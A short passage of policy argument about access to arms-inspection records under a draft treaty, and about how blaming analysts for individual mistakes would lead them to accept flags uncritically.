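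After a visit, the inspected state should be able to see the file on its own site, with secret sources removed, so that it can contest the reason for the inspection instead of a score. An independent auditor should see everything, including the files on sites that inspectors never visited. The draft treaty would need to change, because it would give the United States and China every record immediately and promises smaller countries no equivalent access. Delaying access until the visit is over would let analysts record a suspicion without warning the state they suspect.

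Managers could also undermine the records by using them to punish individual mistakes. An analyst who expects blame for wrongly overriding a flag, but none for wrongly accepting one, will learn to accept flags. Reviewers should therefore examine both kinds of mistake and look for patterns across many cases before judging any one person.
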